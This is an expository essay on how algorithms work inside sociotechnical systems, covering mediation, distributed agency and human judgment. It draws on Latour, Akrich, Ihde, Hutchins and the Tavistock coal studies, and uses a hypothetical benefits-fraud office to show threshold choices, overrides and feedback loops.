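# Algorithms in sociotechnical systems: mediation, distributed agency and the role of human judgment

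## What is an algorithm once people put it to use?

An algorithm is a finite series of exact steps that turns data of a given kind into a result of a given kind. Organisations use algorithms to sort job applicants, score borrowers, advise judges on bail and pick out benefit claims that may be fraudulent. In many of these settings, a member of staff reads the program's result and decides whether to follow it, working under rules that somebody else wrote. The study of algorithms in sociotechnical systems examines this whole arrangement. One recurring idea is that an algorithm mediates a decision, which means that it changes what people notice and aim at as well as what they do. Another is that agency is distributed, so that no one person or machine produces the decision alone. Researchers have also gathered a good deal of evidence on when a person's judgment makes the result better and when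 it makes it worse.

### The procedure and the system around it

Computer scientists use the word "algorithm" narrowly. In *Algorithms and Automation*, Lowrie draws on fieldwork among data scientists in Moscow and summarizes their definitions as a set of formal procedures that work on specific data, in finite time, to give a specific range of outputs. One of the data scientists explained the limits of an algorithm by telling him, "A recipe—even a really good one—isn't a bakery." A bakery also needs customers, and an algorithm does nothing until people supply processing power, storage, data and a problem that somebody wants solved.

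In *Algorithms and their others*, Dourish distinguishes the algorithm from several things that public debate confuses with it, including code and the running machine. A program that sorts a list of names contains a sorting algorithm, but it also contains code for opening files, checking for errors and keeping a log, which programmers would not call part of the algorithm. The algorithm also differs from the machine that runs it. Guessing a password by trying every possibility was once hopeless but is now trivial for simple passwords, because computers have become faster, although the procedure has not changed.

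An algorithm's results also depend on the data it runs on. Activists in the Occupy Wall Street movement noticed that their protests never appeared among Twitter's "trending topics", and some suspected censorship. Twitter's engineers denied it but could not explain why the protests had failed to trend. They knew the formula, but to explain the result they would have had to reconstruct, minute by minute, the mass of posts it had run on. As Dourish points out, the list of topics also influenced what users later searched for and reposted, so the algorithm's output helped to shape its later input.

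In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, the anthropologist Seaver describes an algorithmic system as a mass of small circuits of human response. Brad, an engineer at a music-recommendation company, told Seaver that he judged whether his playlist algorithm worked by listening to it. Brad would change the weight of popularity or tempo, put in a song and hear what came out. If he liked it, a teammate listened, then the team and its product manager, then the whole company and some small groups of users. If those users listened less, the manager reversed the change. Seaver concludes that "there are no unsupervised algorithms" and advises anyone who sees no human in the loop to "look for a bigger loop".

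Seaver's best evidence is how Google corrected a labelling error. In 2015 Google Photos tagged a picture of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both African American, as containing "gorillas". Alciné complained in public, a Google manager wrote to him within hours, and by the next day the tag was gone. According to a later press report that Seaver cites, engineers simply blocked the system from labelling most nonhuman primates. The system behaved differently on the second day because people at Google had changed it, which an account of the algorithm as autonomous cannot explain.

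Seaver is right that people are involved somewhere in producing every output. But if the loop can be widened without limit, it will always contain a person, who may be an engineer who tuned the weights months earlier and can't help someone whose case goes wrong today. It matters a great deal whether the person in the loop sees the particular case and can change its result.

It helps to distinguish the *algorithm*, which is the procedure, from the *algorithmic system*, which is the program together with the data, people, rules and routines that make it work in a given place. Lee and Björklund Larsen, in *How should we theorize algorithms?*, use the metaphor of a car's hood to describe the risk of focusing on only one. Researchers who go under the hood to find the politics built into an algorithm may lose sight of the people who interpret and negotiate its output, while those who stay above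 it and watch the people may forget what the algorithm's makers built it to do.

### Coal mining and the word "sociotechnical"

The idea that a machine's results depend on the people around it is much older than the present interest in algorithms. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) traces it to work on British coal mines in 1949 at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, a London research body. Productivity in the newly nationalised coal industry was not keeping pace with increasing mechanisation. Men were leaving the pits, and absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%.

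Before mechanisation, small groups of miners worked without close supervision and took responsibility for the entire cycle of getting coal. Mechanised "longwall" working, in which a large body of men works one long coal face, broke these groups up. Each man now had a single task, and supervisors coordinated the work, by coercion if necessary. Ken Bamforth, a former miner who was training at the Institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, had returned to self-regulating groups while keeping a higher level of mechanisation. They swapped roles and shifts among themselves. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high.

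Trist and Bamforth published their paper on conventional longwall working in 1951. The regional coal board objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in it, fearing that other miners would come to expect the same. Trist concluded more generally that a work organisation is a "socio-technical system" whose substantive parts are the people and the equipment, and that both economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well these fit each other.

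That is a participant's recollection, thirty years later, of a seam he was not allowed to go on studying. *Alternative Work Organizations*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, describes stronger evidence from a later Tavistock study in the Durham coalfield. The researchers compared two longwall faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with one main task and its own pay. On the other, which the researchers call "composite", 41 men formed one team, rotated through the tasks and split their pay equally. The researchers estimated that the conventional face produced 78% of its potential output, after a generous allowance for its poorer haulage, and the composite face 95%. Men on the conventional face missed 20.0% of their shifts, compared with 8.2% on the composite face.

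The reason was that a quarter of all working time on the conventional face went on extra work that one group had made for another. For instance, the men who shovelled coal on to the conveyor left some behind, and the next group had to clear it before starting its own task. Inspecting the cutting machine would not have revealed this extra work. Nobody objected to it much, because it was paid.

Trist and colleagues concede that they compared only one pair of coal faces, which can show the direction of the difference but not its size, and that the better conventional faces probably outperformed the worse composite ones. The two teams were also paid under different schemes, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the grouping from that of pay. It still supports well enough the central claim that much the same equipment gave quite different results under two ways of organising the work.

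Later writers have used the term *sociotechnical system* in several ways. *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) adopts a version from the philosophy of technology whose three building blocks are technologies, people and institutions. "Institutions" here means rules, from statutes to office habits, rather than organisations. Van de Poel has proposed two more building blocks for AI, artificial agents and the technical rules that govern them, arguing that AI systems adapt by themselves. In this usage, a sociotechnical system is an arrangement of people and technology whose results depend on both and on how they fit together, and an algorithmic system is one kind.

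### A benefits office, step by step

Kudina and van de Poel give the example of an algorithm that a government agency uses to find welfare fraud. A hypothetical office of the same kind receives 10,000 benefit claims a month. A program marks each one "pay" or "investigate", and an officer makes the decision.

The office's developers begin by collecting several years of closed claims, which become the *training data*, the examples from which the program will extract its patterns. Each file needs a label, "fraudulent" or "sound", and somebody has to decide what counts as fraudulent. It could be a conviction, an officer's refusal, or any overpayment, including one caused by an honest mistake on a confusing form. Most old claims have no finding either way because nobody investigated them, so somebody also has to decide whether to count these as sound. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness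 and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, observe that such choices are often made implicitly, as a by-product of which data happened to be available.

Next the developers run a learning procedure on the labelled files. The procedure may well be a standard one that other organizations use for different purposes. It produces a second procedure, the *model*, which scores every new claim from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles the files labelled fraudulent. The developers choose which details of a claim go into the score. They also have to use their own judgment to decide when the model's errors are few enough for the office to start using it, because no calculation determines this.

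To turn scores such as 64 into decisions, a manager sets a *threshold*, say at 70, and the program marks claims at or above it "investigate" and the rest "pay". Suppose 800 claims a month reach 70 and only 300 reach 80. The choice between the two thresholds depends on how many investigators the office employs, and on whether it cares more about catching fraud or about sparing honest people an accusation. Kudina and van de Poel list the second consideration among the things that decide whether such a system is fair. In this office the threshold is a number in a settings file, and the manager may never have thought of it as a choice between those two aims.

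The mark then goes to an officer as a *recommendation*, an output that a person may or may not act on. If she pays a claim marked "investigate", or investigates one marked "pay", her decision is an *override*. The office has a *human in the loop* because no mark takes effect until an officer approves it. Seaver uses the term more broadly, to include the developers and the manager too. The narrower definition used here specifies only who must approve the mark. It does not specify the conditions of her review, which someone in the office also chose: how long she has for the file, whether she sees the score or only the mark, and whether she must justify each override in writing.

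When the office refuses a payment, the claimant can choose whether to appeal. Legislators and managers decide who may appeal, by what date and to whom, and whether the refusal letter mentions that a computer program was involved.

Finally, the outcome goes back into the files, which the developers use the next time they train the model. Most claims marked "investigate" end in a finding, but most marked "pay" do not, so a fraudulent claim that slips through later becomes a training example of a sound one. The program's own accuracy figures will not reveal this weakness. When an officer overrides "investigate" and simply pays, that file also closes without a finding, and nobody learns whether she was right. The office could investigate a random sample of the claims it would otherwise pay, but this costs money and troubles honest people, and someone again has to decide whether to do it.

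### The framing trap

Suppose now that the developers want the program to be fair. Half of the office's claimants live in a northern district and half in a southern one. The developers adjust the model until it marks exactly 100 of every 1,000 honest claimants in each district for investigation. They can prove this from the records, and they report that the system treats the two districts equally.

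Selbst and colleagues call the mistake in that report the *framing trap*, which means modelling only part of the system in which fairness is supposed to hold. They distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, an analyst asks how well outputs match labels. The data frame also takes in the data and the labels themselves, and most technical work on fairness stops there. The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on the output. Their example is the risk score that American judges see when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A vendor may guarantee that, at certain thresholds, racial disparity will stay below some figure. But the judge still decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention, and judges follow the scores inconsistently.

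The guarantee can fail in two ways in the benefits office. In one, officers who are short of time may investigate only people who score above 80, which in effect raises the threshold. The developers balanced the districts at a threshold of 70, and nothing ensures that they are also balanced at 80. If 30 of the 100 honest people the program flagged in the north score above 80, and 70 of the 100 in the south do, the office will investigate more than twice as many honest people in the south, even though its officers treat every score alike and intend no harm.

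Or the officers may follow the threshold but make more exceptions in one district than in the other. Suppose they know the northern employers, recognise their odd payslips, and clear 60 of the 100 honest northerners, but clear only 20 of the 100 honest southerners. That leaves 40 honest people under investigation in the north and 80 in the south. The developers' proof is still correct in both cases, but it covers the marks and not the officers' decisions, which are what affect claimants.

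The equality can survive partial compliance. If officers cleared half of the marked honest claimants in each district and overrode no "pay" marks, the figures would still be equal, at 50 and 50. So before developers can promise equality in the office's decisions, they need to know how officers respond to the marks, and they cannot learn that from the program.

Selbst and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that fairness is a property of social and legal systems and that ascribing it to a tool on its own is a category error. Kudina and van de Poel make a milder claim, that the fairness of a welfare-fraud system "partly" depends on the algorithm. The example of the office supports the milder view. If the program had marked 300 honest southerners instead of 100, the officers would have had far more to correct, so the equal marking was worth having as a starting point. The argument against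 the developers' report holds even if ascribing fairness to a tool is not a category error, because it rests only on the difference between the program's marks and the officers' decisions.

Widening the frame conflicts with programmers' preference for code they can reuse in different settings, as Selbst and colleagues acknowledge. A guarantee that accounts for the habits of particular officers does not carry over to another office. If a second benefits office with different staff and a longer backlog buys the same program, the figures of 100 and 100 may still hold, provided the claimants are similar, but someone will have to count again how many honest people that office investigates.

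## What does it mean to say that an algorithm mediates a decision?

The developers who marked equal numbers of honest claimants in the north and the south assumed that officers would turn the marks into decisions without altering the balance. Sociologists of technology warn against similarly assuming that the program leaves the aims of the people who use it unchanged. A manager who installs it to find fraud may think of it as a faster way of doing what officers already did. According to the mediation view, the program somewhat changes the office's aim, and changes what its officers notice in a file.

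The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave this idea its best-known form. In an early statement of it, *On Technical Mediation* (1994), he says that part of his purpose is to give "activity back to objects". He calls something an *intermediary* if it passes on an aim or a force unchanged, so that knowing the input is enough to predict the output, and a *mediator* if it alters what it passes on.

A program can calculate without any randomness and still change the aim it is supposed to serve, so predictability alone does not make it an intermediary. The benefits program always gives the same claim the same score. But the manager wanted to find fraud, and the program lists claims that resemble old files with a certain label. How closely this list matches the fraudulent claims depends on the label, the data and the threshold.

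### Guns, aeroplanes, projectors and speed bumps

In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) distinguishes four meanings of technical mediation. He begins with the American argument about whether guns kill people or people do. One side holds that carrying a gun can turn an angry citizen into a criminal. The other, which he attributes to the National Rifle Association, holds that a gun only lets its owner do more quickly what he would have done anyway. Latour objects that both sides treat the man and the gun as having fixed characters before the man picks up the gun. He treats the two together as a new agent. Its goal may be the man's original one or the one built into the gun, but he thinks it is more commonly a new goal that belonged to neither. For example, someone who wanted only to injure may want to kill once he has a gun in his hand.

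Latour calls this change of goals *translation*. Before the program arrived, an officer in the benefits office aimed to pay people who were entitled to money and refuse those who were not. Suppose the manager now requires her to write a justification whenever she pays a claim that the program marked "investigate". She doesn't have to explain a decision to investigate, even if the claimant is honest. She may then start to aim for decisions she can defend, which are not always the correct ones. Nobody chose this aim for her. The manager wanted a record of overrides, and the developers wanted accurate marks.

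The next meaning, *composition*, concerns who performs an action. When a chimpanzee sharpens a stick to get at a banana, Latour says that the chimp and the stick together reach it. Flying takes airports and ticket counters as well as pilots and planes, so he writes that "B-52s do not fly, the U.S. Air Force flies." He calls each participant, human or not, an *actant*, although critics dispute whether people and things belong under one term. A refusal in the benefits office takes an officer and a mark, but also an employer's wage record, a legal definition of income and a deadline for sending in missing documents. The manager could therefore change the number of refusals without changing the program or retraining anybody, by giving claimants another two weeks to find a payslip.

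Latour uses an overhead projector to explain *blackboxing*, in which a device that works smoothly hides the parts and people it depends on. During a lecture nobody thinks about the projector. When it fails, repairers open it and find a lens, a bulb and other parts, each of which may have parts of its own. Suppose the benefits program marks 1,600 claims one month instead of the usual 800. The officers complain, and the developers discover that the tax authority has changed the format of its wage data. A line of code now reads some missing wages as zero, so honest claimants appear to have declared earnings that no employer reported. For a few days, the officers and developers can see that the word "investigate" on the screen depends on a data supplier, a file format and a programmer.

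But a scoring program with faulty data keeps producing marks that look just like the old ones, whereas a broken projector goes dark. If the change of format had led the program to mark 790 claims, many of them wrongly, the officers probably wouldn't have noticed. In Latour's account a crisis reveals the hidden parts, but with this kind of system someone may have to look for the fault without a crisis to prompt them.

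For Latour, the most important meaning of mediation is *delegation*, in which people hand over a task to an object. His example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers who might have slowed down to avoid endangering students now slow down to protect their suspension. The engineers could have given this task to a sign or a policeman, but the bump slows cars day and night without the engineers present. Drivers also lose the chance to negotiate, as they could with a policeman.

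The threshold of 70 is a delegated rule of this kind. The manager who set it may have left years ago, yet it still sorts every claim. How closely the mark resembles a speed bump depends on the software around it. If an officer can pay a marked claim with one click, the mark is more like a road sign, which she may ignore. If the payment system will not release the money until she completes a form, the mark is closer to a speed bump, and she may begin to agree with marks to avoid the form. In Latour's story, the head of the university looks out of her window, sees the cars slowing down and is satisfied. A manager who sees that officers agree with 95% of the marks is in much the same position, because she cannot tell from the figure why they agreed.

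### The user whom the designers had in mind

Madeleine Akrich, a French sociologist who worked with Latour on this vocabulary, studied how such aims get into an object. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects* (1992), she argues that designers inevitably guess who will use a thing, including what skills and motives those users will have, and build these guesses into its form. She calls the result a *script*. Like a film script, it sets out roles and a setting, and its intended users may decline to play their parts.

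Akrich's best example is a solar lighting kit that a government agency developed with French industry for use in poorer countries. It had a panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. The designers limited the length of the wires because longer ones would have reduced performance. They used nonstandard plugs and sealed batteries to stop people from tampering with the kit and damaging it, and left out a separate switch for the same reason. When Akrich went to Africa, she found that installers struggled to fit the wires to rooms of different sizes, and that shops outside the capital did not stock the right tubes and batteries. Users often could not reach the only switch, which was on the lamp. The contractor forbade them to call a local electrician and said he would come twice a year to make repairs.

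Each of these choices had a sensible reason, but together they produced a kit that, in Akrich's phrase, "would tolerate only a docile user". It also mattered that the manufacturers' clients were the agency giving the kit and the government receiving it. They wanted a kit that would work in all circumstances, but they would not be living with it. Akrich admits that before she left Paris it had not occurred to her that the plugs might be important.

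Suppose that in the benefits office one button accepts the program's mark and any other decision opens a compulsory text box. The developers have written a script in which an officer normally agrees with the program and must explain herself when she does not. Officers may depart from the script, for instance by typing "ok" in every box. An observer can read the script from the screen but has to watch the officers to find out whether they follow it. As with the lighting kit, the people who bought the program are not the people who use it. A manager may value the text box because it produces a record for auditors, even if officers learn nothing from it.

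Akrich also shows how measuring equipment can lead to accusations. The electricity company in Abidjan, in the Ivory Coast, compared the energy it supplied with the energy it billed. In the suburb of Abobo, which had 66,854 subscribers, the ratio fell from 0.93 to 0.87 in a year, and the company sent in a "strikeforce". Such a fall could come from illegal connections, corrupt employees or a trade in meters. But some customers had defective meters that would stop at a simple tap, and the company told its agents to replace these without penalising the owners. The meter readings did not show whether the cause was a fault or a theft, so people had to judge. A benefits program has a similar limit, because a lie and an honest mistake can produce identical figures in a file.

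### Four relations between people and technology

While Latour and Akrich describe arrangements of people and things from the outside, the American philosopher Don Ihde asks how a technology enters its user's experience. His approach, *postphenomenology*, studies how particular technologies shape perception and action. He distinguishes four relations between a person, a technology and the world.

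*AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three of Don Ihde's four relations between people and technology. In an *embodiment* relation, a person perceives the world through a device, such as a pair of glasses. In a *hermeneutic* relation, she reads a device, such as a thermometer, and infers something about the world. In an *alterity* relation, she deals with the device as a kind of other, as when she negotiates with a cash machine. The fourth is the *background* relation, in which a device such as central heating shapes a person's surroundings while she attends to something else. It is the subject of Braga's *On Don Ihde's Concept of Technological Background Relations* (2024). A FutureLearn course uses brackets to distinguish the first two relations. Embodiment is "(human – technology) → world", which groups the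 glasses with the wearer, and the hermeneutic relation is "human → (technology – world)", which groups the thermometer with what it measures.

A risk score fits the hermeneutic relation, because the officer reads 64 and infers something about the claim. The thermometer responds to heat that is in the room whether or not anyone measures it, but no comparable quantity of fraud in the claim produces the 64. The score depends as much on how the developers labelled old files and which details they counted as on the claim itself. An officer who takes it for a 64% chance of fraud has misread it, since it measures only the claim's resemblance to old files labelled as fraud. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, cite the philosopher Hongladarom's term for this, "double mediation", in which the person perceives a world that the machine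 has already interpreted.

A ranking can fit two of the relations. If the officer sees that a claim is third in a list of 800, she can read its position much as she reads a score. More often, perhaps, the software simply opens the next file, and the ranking determines only which file she reads and how tired she is when she reaches it. This is a background relation, and the ranking is harder for her to dispute than a score because she doesn't see it. The claims at the bottom may wait for months even though nobody decided that they should.

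A chatbot fits the alterity relation best, although people move in and out of it. Yun and colleagues had 22 people talk for a month with "Day", a chatbot designed to seem human, and 11 of them said it had its own agenda. When the researchers revealed the goals programmed into Day, all the participants revised their view of it, but they kept using phrases such as "Day wanted depth". Some sessions felt to participants more like using a tool, and the researchers describe this shift as moving between alterity and embodiment.

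In a related study, Day inferred participants' values from their conversations, and five of 20 preferred its portrait of them to the one based on their own questionnaire answers. Its reasoning persuaded some to change their view of themselves on the spot. This is mediation in the full sense, since the technology changed what they perceived. It is unclear how much of the change was due to the AI, because the researchers did not compare its portrait with, say, one by a friend. A study of a companion chatbot also cannot establish how an officer would treat a chatbot that summarises benefit claims. But it suggests that explaining how such a program works may not stop her from treating it as somebody with intentions.

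### Ultrasound and moral choice

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek extended Ihde's approach to ethics. In *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008), he argues that technologies help to constitute people as moral subjects, using decisions about abortion as his case. He has also written about seeing a scan of his own child, saying that ultrasound "reorganized the relations between our unborn child and ourselves" (quoted in a critical review in Public Discourse). A scan may also reveal a possible abnormality, and the parents then have to decide whether to continue the pregnancy, which they would not have had to decide at that point without the scan. Once scans are routine, declining one is also a choice.

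Saying that a technology helps to *constitute* a choice is a stronger claim than saying that it influences one. If ultrasound merely influenced parents, they would already have a decision to make, and the image would sway it. According to the stronger claim, the scanner is part of the reason that the decision exists and that the parents are responsible for it. The parents still have agency. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2021), in an introduction to Verbeek's work, stresses that everyone involved in designing and using a technology has some say in its moral significance.

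The benefits program changes officers' responsibilities in a similar way. Before it was introduced, paying an ordinary claim was routine processing. If the program marks that claim "investigate", an officer who pays it is overriding the program, and if the claim turns out to be fraudulent, her manager can ask why she ignored the mark. If she pays a fraudulent claim marked "pay", her manager is unlikely to ask about it and she bears less blame, though the loss may be just as large.

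### Recommendations that come back as training data

Unlike a speed bump, which changes only if someone rebuilds it, a learned system can change in response to its users. This happens if developers train the next version on the files those users close, as in the benefits office. The system's recommendations then help produce the evidence that the developers will use to judge them.

A simplified example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the benefits office received 1,000 claims from market traders and 1,000 from taxi drivers, and 100 claims in each group were fraudulent. For no good reason, officers investigated 400 traders but only 200 drivers. They chose at random within each group and detected every fraud they investigated, so they found 40 cases among the traders and 20 among the drivers. The office recorded all other claims as sound, so the recorded rate of fraud was 4% for traders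 and 2% for drivers, although the true rate was 10% for both.

A model trained on these files will score traders as twice as risky as drivers. If the office then divides its 600 investigations in proportion to the scores, it will again investigate 400 traders and 200 drivers and find 40 frauds among the traders and 20 among the drivers, so each year's figures will seem to confirm the model. If the office instead spends all 600 investigations on the riskier-looking group, it will find 60 frauds among the traders and none among the drivers, and the next model will predict that taxi drivers never cheat. Neither outcome requires anyone to be prejudiced against traders.

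The developers could correct the first error by dividing the number of frauds by the number of investigations instead of the number of claims. Forty out of 400 and 20 out of 200 are both 10%. But this works only because the officers chose at random within each group. Once the program picks the most suspicious claims, the investigated ones no longer represent the rest, and if the office has investigated no drivers at all, it can't calculate a rate for them. If the office investigated even 50 drivers at random, it would expect to find about five frauds, too few to measure the rate precisely but almost certainly enough to show that it isn't zero.

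The officers' judgment can create a second loop. Suppose the developers treat any refusal as proof of fraud, and 100 marked claims contain ambiguous evidence. Without the marks, an officer would have refused 30 of them. With the marks, she reads the same evidence more suspiciously and refuses 45. The developers now have 15 more examples of "fraud" that the marks helped create, and the program's measured accuracy rises even though it is no better at finding fraud. If they assume that officers check the program independently, they will mistake the rise for an improvement.

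Neither loop is inevitable, because the developers may never retrain the model, or may use labels that the marks cannot affect, such as the findings of auditors who investigate a random sample without seeing the marks. In other systems, such as Twitter's trending topics, the loop is much faster than in a benefits office.

Akrich had to travel to Africa to find out how people departed from the lighting kit's script. Retraining automatically returns users' decisions to the developers, but not their reasons. If an officer pays a marked trader because she recognises an unusual kind of payslip, the file records a sound claim but contains nothing about the payslip.

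### What does the idea predict?

A sceptic might accept all these examples but say that they only show people using tools. Tools have side effects, and people respond to incentives. On this view, the driver slows down because hitting a speed bump fast could damage his suspension, which he already cared about, so there is no need to say that anything translated his goals. This is a good explanation of the speed bump, and it also explains why officers make fewer overrides when they have to justify them in writing.

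Akrich describes youth groups in rural Senegal that received electric generators from the administration and rented them out to villagers. The fuel tank separated the cost of owning the machine, which the administration had paid, from the cost of running it, which the renter could pay. A solar panel has no fuel tank, and nearly all of its cost is upfront. Akrich argues that replacing a generator with a panel would have changed the youth group's relations with the rest of the village, even though the two devices serve the same purpose.

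This is a prediction, because she did not observe such a replacement and her experience of solar equipment came from other places. An economist who looked closely at the costs could also have made it. The example still counts against the crude version of the tool view, which holds that it is enough to know what a device is for.

The benefits office could test whether the mark mediates officers' decisions or simply informs them by giving two groups of officers the same files and marks. One group would see the mark as soon as they opened a file. The other would write down a provisional decision first, then see the mark and be free to change their minds. Both groups would have the same information when they made their final decisions, so those decisions should be about the same if the mark is only one more piece of evidence. If the mark changes what officers look for as they read, the decisions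 should differ.

The office could also turn the program off after six months. We would then expect officers to go back to their old way of working if they had simply been using a tool, but to keep looking for the details that used to raise a score if the program had trained their attention.

Someone can accept the general theory without accepting these predictions, which come from particular claims about attention. Latour allows the combination of person and device to keep the person's goal, adopt the device's or acquire a new one, and it is hard to imagine a result that fits none of the three. He says that holding the gun modifies a person "more so or less so", depending on everything else that person is connected to. The theory is useful for deciding where to look for an effect, but it cannot predict the effect's size or whether it will improve decisions.

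### Power and institutions

Ihde's scheme includes only one person, one technology and the world. In the benefits office, the person is the officer. The claimant, who has the most to lose from the decision, appears only as part of the world the officer reads about, and the manager who set the threshold does not appear at all.

Critics have made this objection to postphenomenology in general. Longo and Kudina report that the philosopher Andrew Feenberg wants the "human" in postphenomenology to become plural, so that the approach can deal with groups and their politics. Kaplan warns that the approach risks being "naïve to power" if it leaves out history and political economy.

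The objection is weaker against Latour, who writes in *Pandora's Hope* that purposeful action is a property of institutions, not of objects or humans. But saying that the office as a whole refused a claim does not identify who in the office could have prevented the refusal.

Akrich gives a fuller account of power in her study of village electrification in the Ivory Coast. Village elders had traditionally allocated land, and people might move from one plot to another. The authorities required a village to divide its land permanently into private and public property before it could have electricity. The electricity company negotiated with a spokesperson, invariably someone who had left the village and succeeded in the capital. The villagers could reject the terms, but they had reason to accept them, because better teachers and health care were likely to follow. In some newly built towns, the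 electricity bill later became a way of collecting local taxes. Akrich uses this history to answer Langdon Winner, who had argued that certain technologies are political in themselves. The network extended the power of the state, but only after people had agreed to the roles that the authorities offered them.

Verbeek's ultrasound example becomes more political once the law is included. *Seeing, Feeling, Doing* examines laws under which a woman must have an ultrasound scan, and staff must show her the images, before she can end a pregnancy. It argues that these laws make her a "moral spectator" of the foetus, and it questions the assumption behind them that seeing the images will change what she does. Other parents may look with pleasure at images from the same model of scanner, but here a legislature has ordered the viewing. A description of one person looking at one screen would leave out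 that legal requirement.

Verbeek's work does answer the charge that the approach cannot describe power. His 2008 article already draws on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions shape the people they govern. In later work, according to Longo and Kudina, he treats power as part of mediation itself rather than an outside force acting on it. On this reading, the benefits office exercises power over its officers when it makes agreement the easiest option on the screen, even if no manager ever orders them to agree. This doesn't help much in finding out who holds that power, because the button has the same effect on the officer whether a minister insisted on it or a junior designer copied it from another program.

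Longo and Kudina give their own reply, using the example of people who ask chatbots such as ChatGPT to describe them. Users edit, dispute and share these descriptions, which over time affects shared standards for how people present themselves. An apparently private exchange is therefore already a public matter. Longo and Kudina also criticise the common description of AI as a "black box", which usually means that nobody can see how it reaches its results. They think this description encourages the belief that politics is hidden in the code and that disclosure is the main remedy. They point out that gig workers have worked out tactics for gaming Uber's surge pricing without ever seeing the algorithm.

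They are right that publishing the code would not be enough, because most benefit claimants could do nothing with it. The Uber driver can compare prices over hundreds of trips, and the person who asked for a biography can delete a sentence she dislikes, but a claimant may receive only one decision, and she cannot edit it. If the program relied on somebody else's wage record, she cannot show the error until she knows which record it used.

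## Who acts when a person and an algorithm produce a decision together?

When a program marks a benefits claim "investigate" and an officer refuses it, the officer signs the letter, but she might have paid the claim quickly if the program had not marked it. According to the view called *distributed agency*, several people and things produce the refusal together, and no one can attribute it entirely to any one of them.

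Writers use the term "distributed agency" for four claims, and a person can accept some of them without the others. The first is that people and their instruments can together remember or calculate something that none of them does alone. The second is that anything that makes a difference to an action takes part in it, so researchers should describe people and things in the same terms. Some sociologists instead make a third claim, that agency comes in degrees and a chess program has more of it than a door closer. The fourth is that agency may have parts, such as controlling an action and answering for it, which can belong to different parties. Someone can therefore agree that an office's files do part of its remembering without agreeing that a file can act or be blamed.

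### Remembering a landing speed

An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight. As the plane slows to land, the crew extend its slats and flaps, movable surfaces that let the wing produce enough lift at low speed. Extending them too late risks a stall, and extending them too early puts a heavy load on them. The right speeds depend on the plane's weight. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 manage these speeds. He is a cognitive scientist with a pilot's certificate, and he had observed crews on more than 100 flights.

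About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the plane's weight from a display. If it shows 121,600 pounds, he turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a printed booklet. The card lists a minimum speed for each wing setting, such as 227 knots with everything retracted and 177 with the slats out, and a landing speed of 128. He puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads the speeds aloud. Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the rim of his own airspeed dial.

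The crew get much busier later in the approach. As the plane slows, the needle on the dial moves towards the first bug, and the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever. Neither has to recall the number 227 or even read it off the scale, because both can see that the needle is close to the bug.

Hutchins argues that speed bugs give a pilot a different task from remembering, which is to judge whether two things are close together. He rejects the common description of the bugs as memory aids because they do not improve the pilot's own memory. Hutchins attributes the remembering to the cockpit as a whole. By "memory" he means that the system creates a record, keeps it and later uses it to organise what happens next.

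Anyone who accepts this claim has to accept that definition, which also fits a shopper with a list. A sceptic can reply that the pilots do the remembering with the help of instruments. The choice of word matters less than the claim that nobody could predict how the crew will perform from the pilots' memories alone. Once the bugs are in place, a pilot can forget a speed without harm, but picking the wrong card may put the same wrong speeds on both dials. The pilots can catch that mistake because each card has the weight printed on it and they usually post it a few inches below the weight display.

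Hutchins calls his account "somewhat stylized", and he bases it on an airline's manual as well as his own observations. He explains how the arrangement works, but he does not compare crews who use the speed bugs with crews who don't, so he can't show how many errors it prevents.

Hutchins's analysis is useful in the benefits office. After the change of format, the program read some missing wages as zero. The same zero might affect the score, appear in the summary on the officer's screen and end up in the refusal letter. Comparing the three would not reveal the error, because they all come from one record. If the screen showed where the wage figure came from and when it arrived, the officer would have something to check it against, as the pilots do with the weight on the card. She can see this without believing that the record has aims of its own, just as Hutchins attributes memory to the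 cockpit as a whole rather than to the card.

### The same words for people and things

Michel Callon, who developed *actor-network theory* with Latour, described the actions of humans and nonhumans in the same terms. The theory traces how actants, human or not, become linked. In a 1986 study, Callon described three marine biologists who wanted to restock a bay in Brittany with scallops. They had seen a technique in Japan in which scallop larvae attach themselves to collectors that shelter them from predators. In the bay, few larvae attached. Later, the local fishermen fished the young scallops, although their representatives had agreed to leave them alone. Callon described both events as refusals to play the part that the biologists had assigned.

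Latour defines an actor as "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference". Schrape (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action* that this definition makes the effect decisive and treats how it comes about as secondary. Latour's example is the automatic door closer, which replaced porters and required visitors to get through the door in time. To find out what such a thing contributes, Latour suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. If an officer without the program would spend six minutes on a first reading of each claim, 10,000 claims a month would take 1,000 hours, the work of six or seven full-time officers.

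That is a good way to measure how much work the office has handed over, but it doesn't measure how differently the officers might have done that work.

The proposal to treat people and things alike can be read as a rule of method or as a claim about the world. A researcher who adopts it as a method only has to avoid deciding in advance which of them made the difference. A researcher who accepts it as a claim about the world must hold that no difference in kind between an officer and a mark matters for explaining what the office does. Critics have mostly attacked the second reading, though some of their arguments also apply to the first.

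The best-known attack is Collins and Yearley's *Epistemological chicken* (1992), named after the game in which players dare one another to stay longest in the path of traffic. The two sociologists of science thought their colleagues were competing in a similar way to give up one common-sense distinction after another. They put a dilemma to Callon. If his claims about the scallops rest on the biologists' evidence, he is repeating the biologists with less expertise, and giving back to natural science the authority that sociologists had set out to examine. If his claims don't rest on that evidence, it is hard to see what they rest on.

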